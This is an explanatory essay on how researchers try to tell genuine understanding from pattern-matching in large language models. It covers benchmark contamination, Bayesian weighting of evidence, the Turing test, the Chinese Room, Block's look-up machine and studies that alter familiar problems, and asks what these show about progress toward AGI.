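# Telling Understanding from Pattern-Matching in AI: The Observable Signs and What They Show About Progress Toward AGI

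## What understanding and pattern-matching mean, and how a sign can tell them apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work a capable human can, including learning new kinds of work. Forecasters disagree about how near such a system is, in good part because they disagree about what existing systems already do. Some think large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar products, understand what they write about and can pursue goals. Others think they recombine patterns from their training text. A system that understands should cope with work nobody prepared it for, whereas a pattern-matcher should get worse as relevant examples become rarer.

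OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, newly released in September 2026, did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so a player must work out both the rules and the goal. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promoted the result and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, didn't dispute the score but replied that the test covers only a specific part of AGI and that he expected Astra to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called the result meaningful progress in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

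Part of the difficulty is that AGI is defined in different ways. Researchers adopted the term around 2000 because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while ARC Prize requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates generality from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that, on a generous reading, AGI has already arrived. Part of their reasoning, as Erika Johnson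 explained in an article for the University of California, is that no individual human can do every cognitive task either. Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold for his remark, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

The argument would have continued even with a shared definition. If AGI includes learning new kinds of work, a forecaster has to judge from test results how a system will do on work that the tests didn't include. That judgement depends on how the system arrived at its answers.

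### Why training makes memory and understanding hard to separate

To train an LLM, developers first split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of such adjustments, developers train the model further on examples of well-followed instructions, on human ratings of its answers and, for reasoning models, on working through a problem before answering (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the resulting model as an approximation to how likely each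 continuation is in a given context. The model is not a table of stored sentences. Most of its output recombines patterns from many sources, although boilerplate and famous passages can come out word for word.

A good answer is hard to interpret because the training text is so large. Corpora have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, and one that includes much of the public internet probably includes many published test questions too. Researchers use the term contamination when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, so researchers look for indirect evidence. One method hides an answer option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. A model that can supply the wrong answers as well as the right one was very likely trained on the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly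 Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models restore missing options from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, far more often than chance would explain.

Exact copies of test items in training data are easier to detect than reworded ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search of the open training data of a model called Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", texts that pose the same task as a test item in different words or supply the insight the item needs. The search found duplicates for major reasoning benchmarks. Training models on duplicates of some items could also raise accuracy on the remaining items of the same benchmark, but mostly not on related benchmarks. The models therefore gained more than memory of particular questions, but much less than a general ability to reason.

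The opposite mistake is to attribute a correct answer to memorisation when it has another explanation. A model may complete a sentence correctly because the sentence was in its training data or merely because it is a common sort of sentence. One definition of memorisation separates the two by comparing the model with another that never saw the sentence in training. If the other model completes it equally well, memory of the sentence does not explain the success. Using a second model takes a lot of compute at the scale of current systems, so *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure that needs less compute and accounts for how common a piece of text is.

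### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Understanding here means grasping how the parts of something depend on one another, as shown by correct answers about changed or new cases. The philosopher James Woodward ties it to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. Pattern-matching means producing answers based on their resemblance to stored examples or templates, without any representation of what makes the answers right.

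Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, a review by researchers in cognitive science, philosophy and computer science, put the contrast into two imaginary programs. Both programs receive a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured falls and returns the matching entry. EQUATION holds no measurements and computes

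d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION loses because its formula leaves out air friction. Real objects fall through air, and LOOK-UP's measurements include the effect.

In the review, "Dr Benchmark", a scientist who goes by scores, could conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. "Dr Decode" would prefer EQUATION, because the formula captures something about how the distances arise that is at best implicit in the table. Both accept the scores but disagree about what they measure. LOOK-UP's seven-point lead comes from the overlap between the test and the table, and would vanish if different test items were chosen.

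Suppose LOOK-UP's table lists only whole seconds from 1 to 5, and ignore air resistance for simplicity. If both systems are asked about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing because it has no entry for that time.

A slightly more capable table is a better comparison for an LLM. If LOOK-UP averages the two nearest entries, 19.6 metres for 2 seconds and 44.1 for 3, it answers 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds. The error is about 4%, and a lenient examiner would accept it. But at 10 seconds, a straight line through the last two entries gives 343 metres, while the formula gives 490. So a new question is a good test only if it differs enough from the stored ones in a way that affects the answer. Researchers call such a question out-of-distribution. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks, that success on held-out questions from the same source as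 the training questions goes beyond the training set but does not show that a system can handle other kinds of cases.

### What understanding consists in, and what is only evidence of it

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode need a theory of understanding to settle their dispute. Chen and colleagues describe two main families of theories without choosing between them.

On a model-based account, understanding consists in an internal property of the system, such as a representation or an algorithm. Many AI researchers look for a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides the system's behaviour. EQUATION contains the quadratic relation between time and distance and LOOK-UP does not, so EQUATION counts as understanding more, even on questions where the two programs give identical answers. It is hard to say which internal properties count and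 how to detect them reliably. An internal property may also go unused. If a student's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but the student keeps misapplying it, few teachers would say that the student understands the law.

On ability-based accounts, which start from that last worry, understanding consists in what a system can do. Two precedents are Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word lies in its use and Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation. An ability extends beyond the questions on the test, so LOOK-UP's 83% doesn't settle the matter in its favour, and the unlisted time point favours EQUATION. The difficulty for these accounts is inferring an ability from observed answers. If EQUATION does well in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Bad test conditions can also hide an ability, and developers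 who optimise a system for a benchmark can raise the score without raising the ability.

The two families agree about LOOK-UP and EQUATION but disagree about a table so large that it has no gaps, as in the philosopher Ned Block's look-up-table thought experiment.

Either kind of account can add a further requirement, such as one about causal history. When an image classifier sorts a picture into "class 949", the label is about strawberries because people gave that number to photographs of strawberries. Philosophers disagree about how this requirement applies to LLMs. Some think a model refers to strawberries because it learned from people who had encountered them, while others insist on senses or an intention to communicate. Causal history can even strengthen the case that LOOK-UP understands something, since a table of real measurements is directly tied to real falling objects, though it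 would understand something narrow rather than gravity.

The other possible requirement is subjective experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that her daughter hasn't felt it, even if she can explain the word. There is no accepted way to measure experience, so we can't readily tell whether either of the two programs meets this requirement. A forecaster who insists on it will learn little about understanding from any test score, but can still use the score to predict what the system will do at work, which is most of what forecasting AGI requires.

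The review's most important distinction for the use of tests is between what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence of it. Bar examiners, for example, treat a high score as evidence that a law graduate can practise, because people who score well usually also have relevant knowledge, experience and an ability to apply rules to new facts. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but the exam was not designed to show whether it has these too. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that such exams cannot distinguish a system that regurgitates training data from one with flexible ability. On a model-based account of understanding, an exam score can only ever be indirect evidence, whereas on an ability-based account it can be part of what constitutes understanding, though only for the abilities the exam sampled.

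A claim about understanding also depends on which system it describes, because a model with tools may perform very differently from one without them. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model that can query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics tasks, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 likewise depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize measured 62.7% when Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. A claim that Astra understands the games is therefore about Astra running in one of these two setups.

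### Agency

Agency means choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal and adjusting them when circumstances change. For testing, ARC Prize divides it into exploring to gather information, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a route to them. An LLM on its own produces text. It becomes part of something more like an agent when developers connect it to tools, let software run some of its output as commands, and feed the results back as new input. Lin notes that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each step is still next-token prediction.

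A system can have understanding without agency. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, but it has no goal and takes no action. An LLM that explains tides correctly and then does nothing until the next question likewise has understanding without agency.

The reverse combination is less familiar but easy to build. An engineer could connect LOOK-UP to a machine that drops balls onto a moving cart. The machine reads the fall time from the table, releases a ball, and adjusts the next release if the ball misses. It chooses actions to reach a goal and corrects its errors, but its only information about falling is the table. On a tower taller than the table covers, it can improve only by trial and error.

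The two qualities therefore need separate evidence, and forecasters weight them differently. Chen, Belkin and colleagues do not count autonomy towards intelligence, so their claim that AGI exists needs no evidence of agency, but someone who expects AGI to run a research project for months needs a lot of that evidence. Fluent first-person talk is poor evidence in either case, because developers train chat assistants to produce it.

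### How much one sign should change a forecast

A sign, or indicator, is an observation that is more likely if a system understands (or has agency) than if it does not. How much more likely is the whole of its value. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a forecaster gives to understanding over pattern-matching before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the system understands, divided by its probability if the system only matches patterns. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, or about a 91% probability that the system understands, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however remarkable the observation.

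Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan and asked it for routes between various points. Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025) reports that the model gave accurate directions 99% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the model contains a map, though many people would infer one from it. For illustration, the probability of such high accuracy might be 0.98 if the model has a coherent map of Manhattan. It might be 0.90 if the model has instead learned a very large number of local rules about turns from a very large number of trips, because those rules would also work well on ordinary trips. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, and a forecaster who began with a 50% probability that the model has a map should move to 52%.

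Vafa's team then tried to assemble a single street map from the model's directions. The result had invented roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonals through a right-angled grid. Suppose a model with a coherent map would produce a result this bad only 5% of the time, through some fault in the reconstruction, and a model with a collection of local rules would do so 80% of the time. That ratio of 1 to 16 would, on its own, lower the forecaster's probability that the model has a coherent map from 50% to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but with moderate changes to them the reconstruction would still be strong evidence about the map, unlike the 99% accuracy. The conclusion applies only to this model and Manhattan's streets, not to LLMs in general.

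Contamination raises the probability that a pattern-matcher passes, which is the denominator of the ratio, and so moves the ratio towards 1. A good test lowers that probability by posing questions on which a pattern-matcher should fail, whether or not humans find them hard. The claim that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine their training text, is useful here to the extent that it predicts failure on truly new problems. If its defenders explain every later success as more abstract recombination, their hypothesis predicts success as firmly as its rival does, and no test result can count for or against it.

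The formula also shows two ways forecasters can disagree about the same result. They may start from different odds. If one starts at 4 to 1 in favour of understanding and the other at 1 to 4, a sign with a ratio of 3 moves the first to 12 to 1 (from 80% to 92%) and the second to 3 to 4 (from 20% to 43%). Both have responded correctly but still disagree, so they need more evidence. If they use several signs, they can simply multiply the ratios together only if the signs are independent. Forecasters may also disagree about the ratio itself. Walsh objects to the claims for Astra on these grounds. He holds that a system well short of AGI could pass ARC-AGI-3, so more scores from the same test would not answer his objection.

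### Whether there are only two possibilities

Some researchers would add a third hypothesis, or many more, to the two considered so far. Keller and Eisenmann call the all-or-nothing view of cognition a misconception. On that view, understanding is either present at the human level or absent, so any task on which people succeed and a model fails proves that the model lacks it, and critics can dismiss the model's successes as memorisation. Human abilities, however, vary between people and develop over years. Chen and colleagues also allow for degrees of understanding. One of their two accounts measures depth by how basic the principles inside a system are (Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's, which follow from them), and the other by how wide a range of cases the system handles. Lin credits current models with "functional understanding" in bounded domains, meaning the capacity to use information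 appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have the embodied, experiential kind that humans have.

Others still distinguish understanding from pattern-matching but draw the line elsewhere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the work of Yildirim and Paul, who credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections good enough for useful predictions, but not with grounded, conceptual knowledge. Some cognitive scientists reply that even this is too generous and that LLMs know nothing in the human sense. They think the difference is one of kind, so better scores do not narrow it.

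Chess offers limited evidence for telling understanding from pattern-matching. Openings have a huge written record and odd positions have almost none, so a researcher can vary how much relevant material a model is likely to have seen. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that every model played worse as relevant examples became sparser. The decline alone has a likelihood ratio not far from 1, because a pure pattern-matcher would also get worse as its nearest examples grew more distant, and human players get worse in strange positions too. How badly the models played where examples were sparse is more informative. Without step-by-step reasoning, they fell to the level of random moves, which a player with even a modest grasp of the game would not do. With reasoning they did better, though each extra token of reasoning improved their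 play less in those positions than in familiar ones.

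## Conceptual arguments: can any behaviour settle the question?

Judging a model by its chess moves or street directions assumes that behaviour can reveal understanding. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about that assumption since 1950. That year, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes what people now call the Turing test. Turing expected that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

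### What passing the Turing test showed

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a simplified version of the test online, in which interrogators talked to one witness at a time. With the best prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of its games, while real people passed in 66% of theirs. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the full three-party game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then said which was the person.

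The systems were three LLMs and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Each LLM received a short prompt to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and rarely writes more than five words. The table shows how often, across 1,023 games, the interrogator took the machine for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

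| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four. This persuaded few people that GPT-4.5 understands what it writes, and the details of the study suggest why. The persona doubled the model's win rate without changing its weights, which means much of the score reflects its manner. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited style when explaining their verdicts. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a participant was human.

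ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which is also awkward for the test. The program looks for keywords and returns stock phrases, so a sentence containing "father" might prompt it to ask what else comes to mind about the father. It did well partly because some interrogators thought an AI would never be so rude. Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. They add that stylistic tricks cannot fully explain a machine's success, since it has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game.

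*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, a critique in The New Atlantis, objects that Turing asserted without argument that a machine that convinces observers is thinking. His defenders reply that we have no other way to judge whether other people think. Most of the weaknesses above come from limiting the test to five minutes of chat with untrained interrogators, and a longer test with experts would remove some of them. Two older thought experiments are meant to work against any behavioural test, however hard.

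### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that even a perfect performance by a machine would not prove that it understands. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to others, and they identify symbols only by shape. To people outside the room, the incoming symbols are questions and the outgoing ones are answers. With good enough rules, the answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle understands none of them. Since a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

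According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rule book, notes and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the entire system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Several philosophers think this answer fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives one of their reasons, due to Cole. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't be Searle's, because his height, memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If running the program creates something that understands Chinese, that thing is not Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about what it understands. This leaves open whether the room understands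 anything, but it removes Searle's main reason for saying that it doesn't.

The argument is also too general to help compare systems. Searle applied it even to a program that reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which he pictured as a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. The argument would apply equally to LOOK-UP and EQUATION, so we can't use it to decide which understands more about falling objects.

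### Block's machine and the limits of storage

Ned Block's thought experiment is closer to the worry about LLMs, because his machine works entirely from memory. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he gave the best behavioural definition of conversational intelligence he could construct, which was the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that fits this definition. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

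Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had come up with every clever thing it typed. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. If Block is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Nobody could build the machine, as a calculation for an LLM shows. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a conversation is 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words. Any of the 50,000 tokens could stand at each position, so the number of possible conversations is

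50,000^1,000 = 10^(1,000 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^(1,000 × 4.699) = 10^4,699

The table needs fewer entries than this, because most of these sequences are gibberish and the programmers have to store only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. A fairer count includes only the interrogator's half of the conversation, about 2,000 characters, and only plausible English. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^2,000, or 10^602, plausible versions of that half. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, puts the information capacity of the universe at no more than about 10^120 bits. Even at one bit per entry, the smaller table would fill about 10^482 universes.

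Shieber, a computer scientist, used the same reasoning to calculate how long a test must be to expose pure memorisation. Even after raising the limit to 10^200 bits to be safe, he found that about 140 words were enough, or less than a minute of talk. He refined the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). In a blog post about that paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he wrote that the longest test a memorising machine could pass would last a few seconds.

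Shieber also explained how a limited number of questions can support a claim about a general capacity. Suppose a system would respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks. If examiners pick 1,000 sequences at random, the chance that it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them is less than about 1 in 10^27. But real examiners tend to ask the kinds of questions people have asked before, which are also the kinds in the training data, so their questions are not a random sample of everything anyone could say.

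Block anticipated the objection about size. He roughly estimated the number of conversations at 10^1,500 and replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. That is a fair answer for his purpose, since one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes even the logical point in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that what matters is the character of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes. But a forecaster is interested in machines that can exist, and for those Shieber's calculation shows decisively that a system that succeeds broadly on unseen input is not a pure table.

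A system that doesn't rely on a table of stored conversations may still be a long way from understanding. Block himself suggested a hybrid machine that combines a relatively small number of stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks. Templates need far less storage than conversations. One template with five slots and 1,000 fillers for each covers 10^15 sentences, so a system with millions of templates and some rules for combining them could handle a great deal of new input. It would fail where the answer depends on something that none of its templates represents. The Manhattan model, which gives accurate directions but has an incoherent map, seems to be a real system of roughly this kind. Shieber's argument also needs the premise that anything able to converse sensibly without such a table is intelligent, which people who think LLMs match patterns reject. The calculation therefore leaves open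 how far a system's rules extend beyond the examples it learned from.

### The octopus and learning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, that a model that learns only by predicting text has no way to learn meaning, because it receives only form. They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.

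In their example, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict what one islander, B, will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other islander, A, writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, and the octopus can't give her useful advice.

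Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expected failures in behaviour, and this part of their case now looks weak, because today's chat models readily give advice about bears and sticks. The comparison is imperfect, though, since the models' training text contains far more about bears than the cable carried, and developers now also train many models on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller allowed that a model could learn some meaning from data linking words to something outside language.

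One reply to the octopus argument is based on words' causal connections to the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers came to think from around 1980 that a word's meaning depends on these connections. They can run through other people, so someone who has only overheard a physicist's name can use it to ask who she is. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that LLMs may refer to things in a similar second-hand way. But this shows very little understanding, since the person asking about the physicist may know only her name.

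Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill gave another reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They think that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and text preserves many of these relations. Writers often mention that ice melts when it warms up and that things dropped from higher up take longer to land. If understanding is a grasp of how things depend on one another, then text contains much of the relevant information. Whether a given model has learned the dependence or only the usual phrasing is an empirical question, which researchers can approach by examining its internal structure.

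Searle would have rejected both replies. When critics proposed giving the computer cameras and a robot body, he imagined the camera's output reaching the room as digits on a ticker tape. The digits would be further symbols that meant nothing to the man inside.

### Whether understanding needs consciousness

The Chinese Room is persuasive in large part because we imagine how it feels to follow the rules without knowing what the symbols mean. By 2010 Searle was stating his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support that version. Someone could hold that running a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

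Philosophers disagree about whether understanding needs consciousness. Earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea, according to Chen and colleagues, but some recent ones think that conscious imagination is essential to understanding. A person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still grasp the fact much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.

On the other side, suppose someone is asked "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and correctly answers 12, but consciously experiences hearing a question about 10 and 14. It is hard to see what the right experience would have added to the answer. If understanding did require experience, a being that behaved exactly like a person but felt nothing would understand nothing, yet its friends could not detect this and it would make no difference to natural selection.

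The writer Andy Masley relies on Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), he argues that understanding mostly needs neither, and that where it does need consciousness, it needs only access consciousness, which current models can have. The peppercorn example can be read in his favour. The picture may help because of how it feels, or because it puts the ratio in a form the person can use in further reasoning, and a machine could have the second benefit without the feeling.

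### The dispute in 2026 and the choice of signs

The two sides still disagree sharply. Masley thinks current models have what real thinking and understanding require. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, holds that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same. In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* (2026), he responds to Undark magazine's interviews with five experts, most of whom took the opposite view. Bender, one of the five, said the difference lies in how people attach meaning to words. Downes complains that the experts never explain how people do this, and suspects that they don't know.

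Bender now also rejects the terms of the debate. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, and the Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports her view that current tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. In 2023, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder took a middle position, suggesting that chatbots understand some of what they write in the way that people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions but without a deep grasp of why the equations are as they are.

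These positions require different evidence. On an ability-based account, behaviour can settle the question if the test goes well beyond what the system could have stored or covered with templates. People who agree with Block, or who hold a model-based account, also need evidence of how the system works internally. Bender and Koller's argument makes training history relevant too, because the same answer would count for less from a model trained only on text than from one whose training linked words to things.

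Searle's argument covers every possible program, so no test score and no discovery about a program's workings could count against it. The same is true of the view that understanding requires conscious experience. But Searle assumed the room's answers were flawless, so someone could agree with him completely and still expect AGI within a year. Masley observes that people who deny that AI can think often conclude that it will never discover anything new. The Chinese Room doesn't support that conclusion. To support it, they would need to say which tasks the system will fail and why, as Bender and Koller did with the bear.

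## Tests that alter familiar problems

A pattern-matcher should fail when a problem is altered so that it no longer resembles stored examples but is little harder for anyone who understands it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst used this idea in the early 1900s to test Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. When Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, Hans mostly failed, because he had been responding to small movements of the questioner's head. Melanie Mitchell cites Hans as a warning in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and could adapt the ones psychologists use with babies and animals.

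For an LLM, researchers start with a problem the model solves. They change something that should not matter, such as a name, a number or an irrelevant clause, or they change one rule and ask for the new answer. Then they measure how far accuracy falls. Some fall is compatible with understanding, because the change may make the problem harder for anyone, so the measure needs a human control:

excess drop = (model's original score − model's altered score) − (humans' original score − humans' altered score)

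If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 70% on the altered problems and people's falls from 96% to 90%, the model's drop is 19 points larger (25 − 6). Without the human figures, a drop caused by a harder test could be mistaken for a failure to understand.

If each of the four scores comes from 100 independent answers, the excess of 19 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 31. A model that writes thousands of words of working should be compared with people who have time, pencil and paper. Most of the studies below did not collect the human scores that the formula requires.

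### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school word problems, and by 2024 the best models answered about 95% of them correctly. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, to find out how much of that success came from familiarity. Each template produced 50 versions, so the paper tested every model on 50 sets of 100 questions that needed the same steps as the originals. Other versions added one or two clauses that affected the answer. A further set, called NoOp for "no operation", added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

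In one NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
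|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems barely lowered GPT-4o's score. Several smaller models' scores fell more, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the original problems were in the models' training data. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that the comparison ignored the uncertainty in the original scores, which came from only 100 questions each. The drops were no longer significant under a statistical test that accounted for this uncertainty.

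Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points across the 50 versions of the test. A model with a 79.1% chance of getting each question right would have shown about 4.1, so chance alone could explain the variation. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept this calculation but reject its assumptions. They think that someone who understands a question will get it right whatever names it uses, so that person's score should not vary between versions. A pupil who understood the material wouldn't have the same 79.1% chance on every question. But the researchers assumed that human variation on such questions is extremely small and did not measure it.

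The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect, one that would remain under any statistical test. GPT-4o scored 32 points lower than on the questions with only new names and numbers, and o1-preview scored 15 points lower. Most of the models given eight worked examples of the same question without the irrelevant clause improved little.

The result lacks a human control. School problems rarely contain useless information, so a pupil may reasonably assume that every number matters. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school children how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was, and most calculated an age. Some NoOp questions could make an adult hesitate too, such as one that asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. GPT-4o's drop beyond what people would show is therefore probably less than 32 points, though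 few adults would subtract the small kiwis.

The newest model in the study, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, so these scores are out of date. They still show which changes lowered accuracy. By then, changing the numbers in a problem barely affected the strongest models' scores, but adding a misleading clause lowered them noticeably.

### Changing a rule

Changing the names in a problem doesn't change how to solve it, but changing a rule can make the habitual answer wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks. They asked models to add in base 9, write programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, judge whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped, and give chords for a retuned guitar. Base 9 has no digit above 8, so 27 + 62 is 100, but a system that falls back on ordinary addition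 will answer 89.

A model might fail such a test only because it missed the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added an easy question that depended on the new rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 beat chance on most of the variants but did consistently and substantially worse on them than on the originals. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill at these tasks but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

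The models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 8 and 16 appear more often in text because programmers use them. If the difficulty lay only in leaving base 10, all four bases should have caused about as much trouble. The results therefore suggest that familiarity mattered, at least for models from 2023. This partly answers the objection that people who have used base 10 all their lives would make mistakes in base 9 too.

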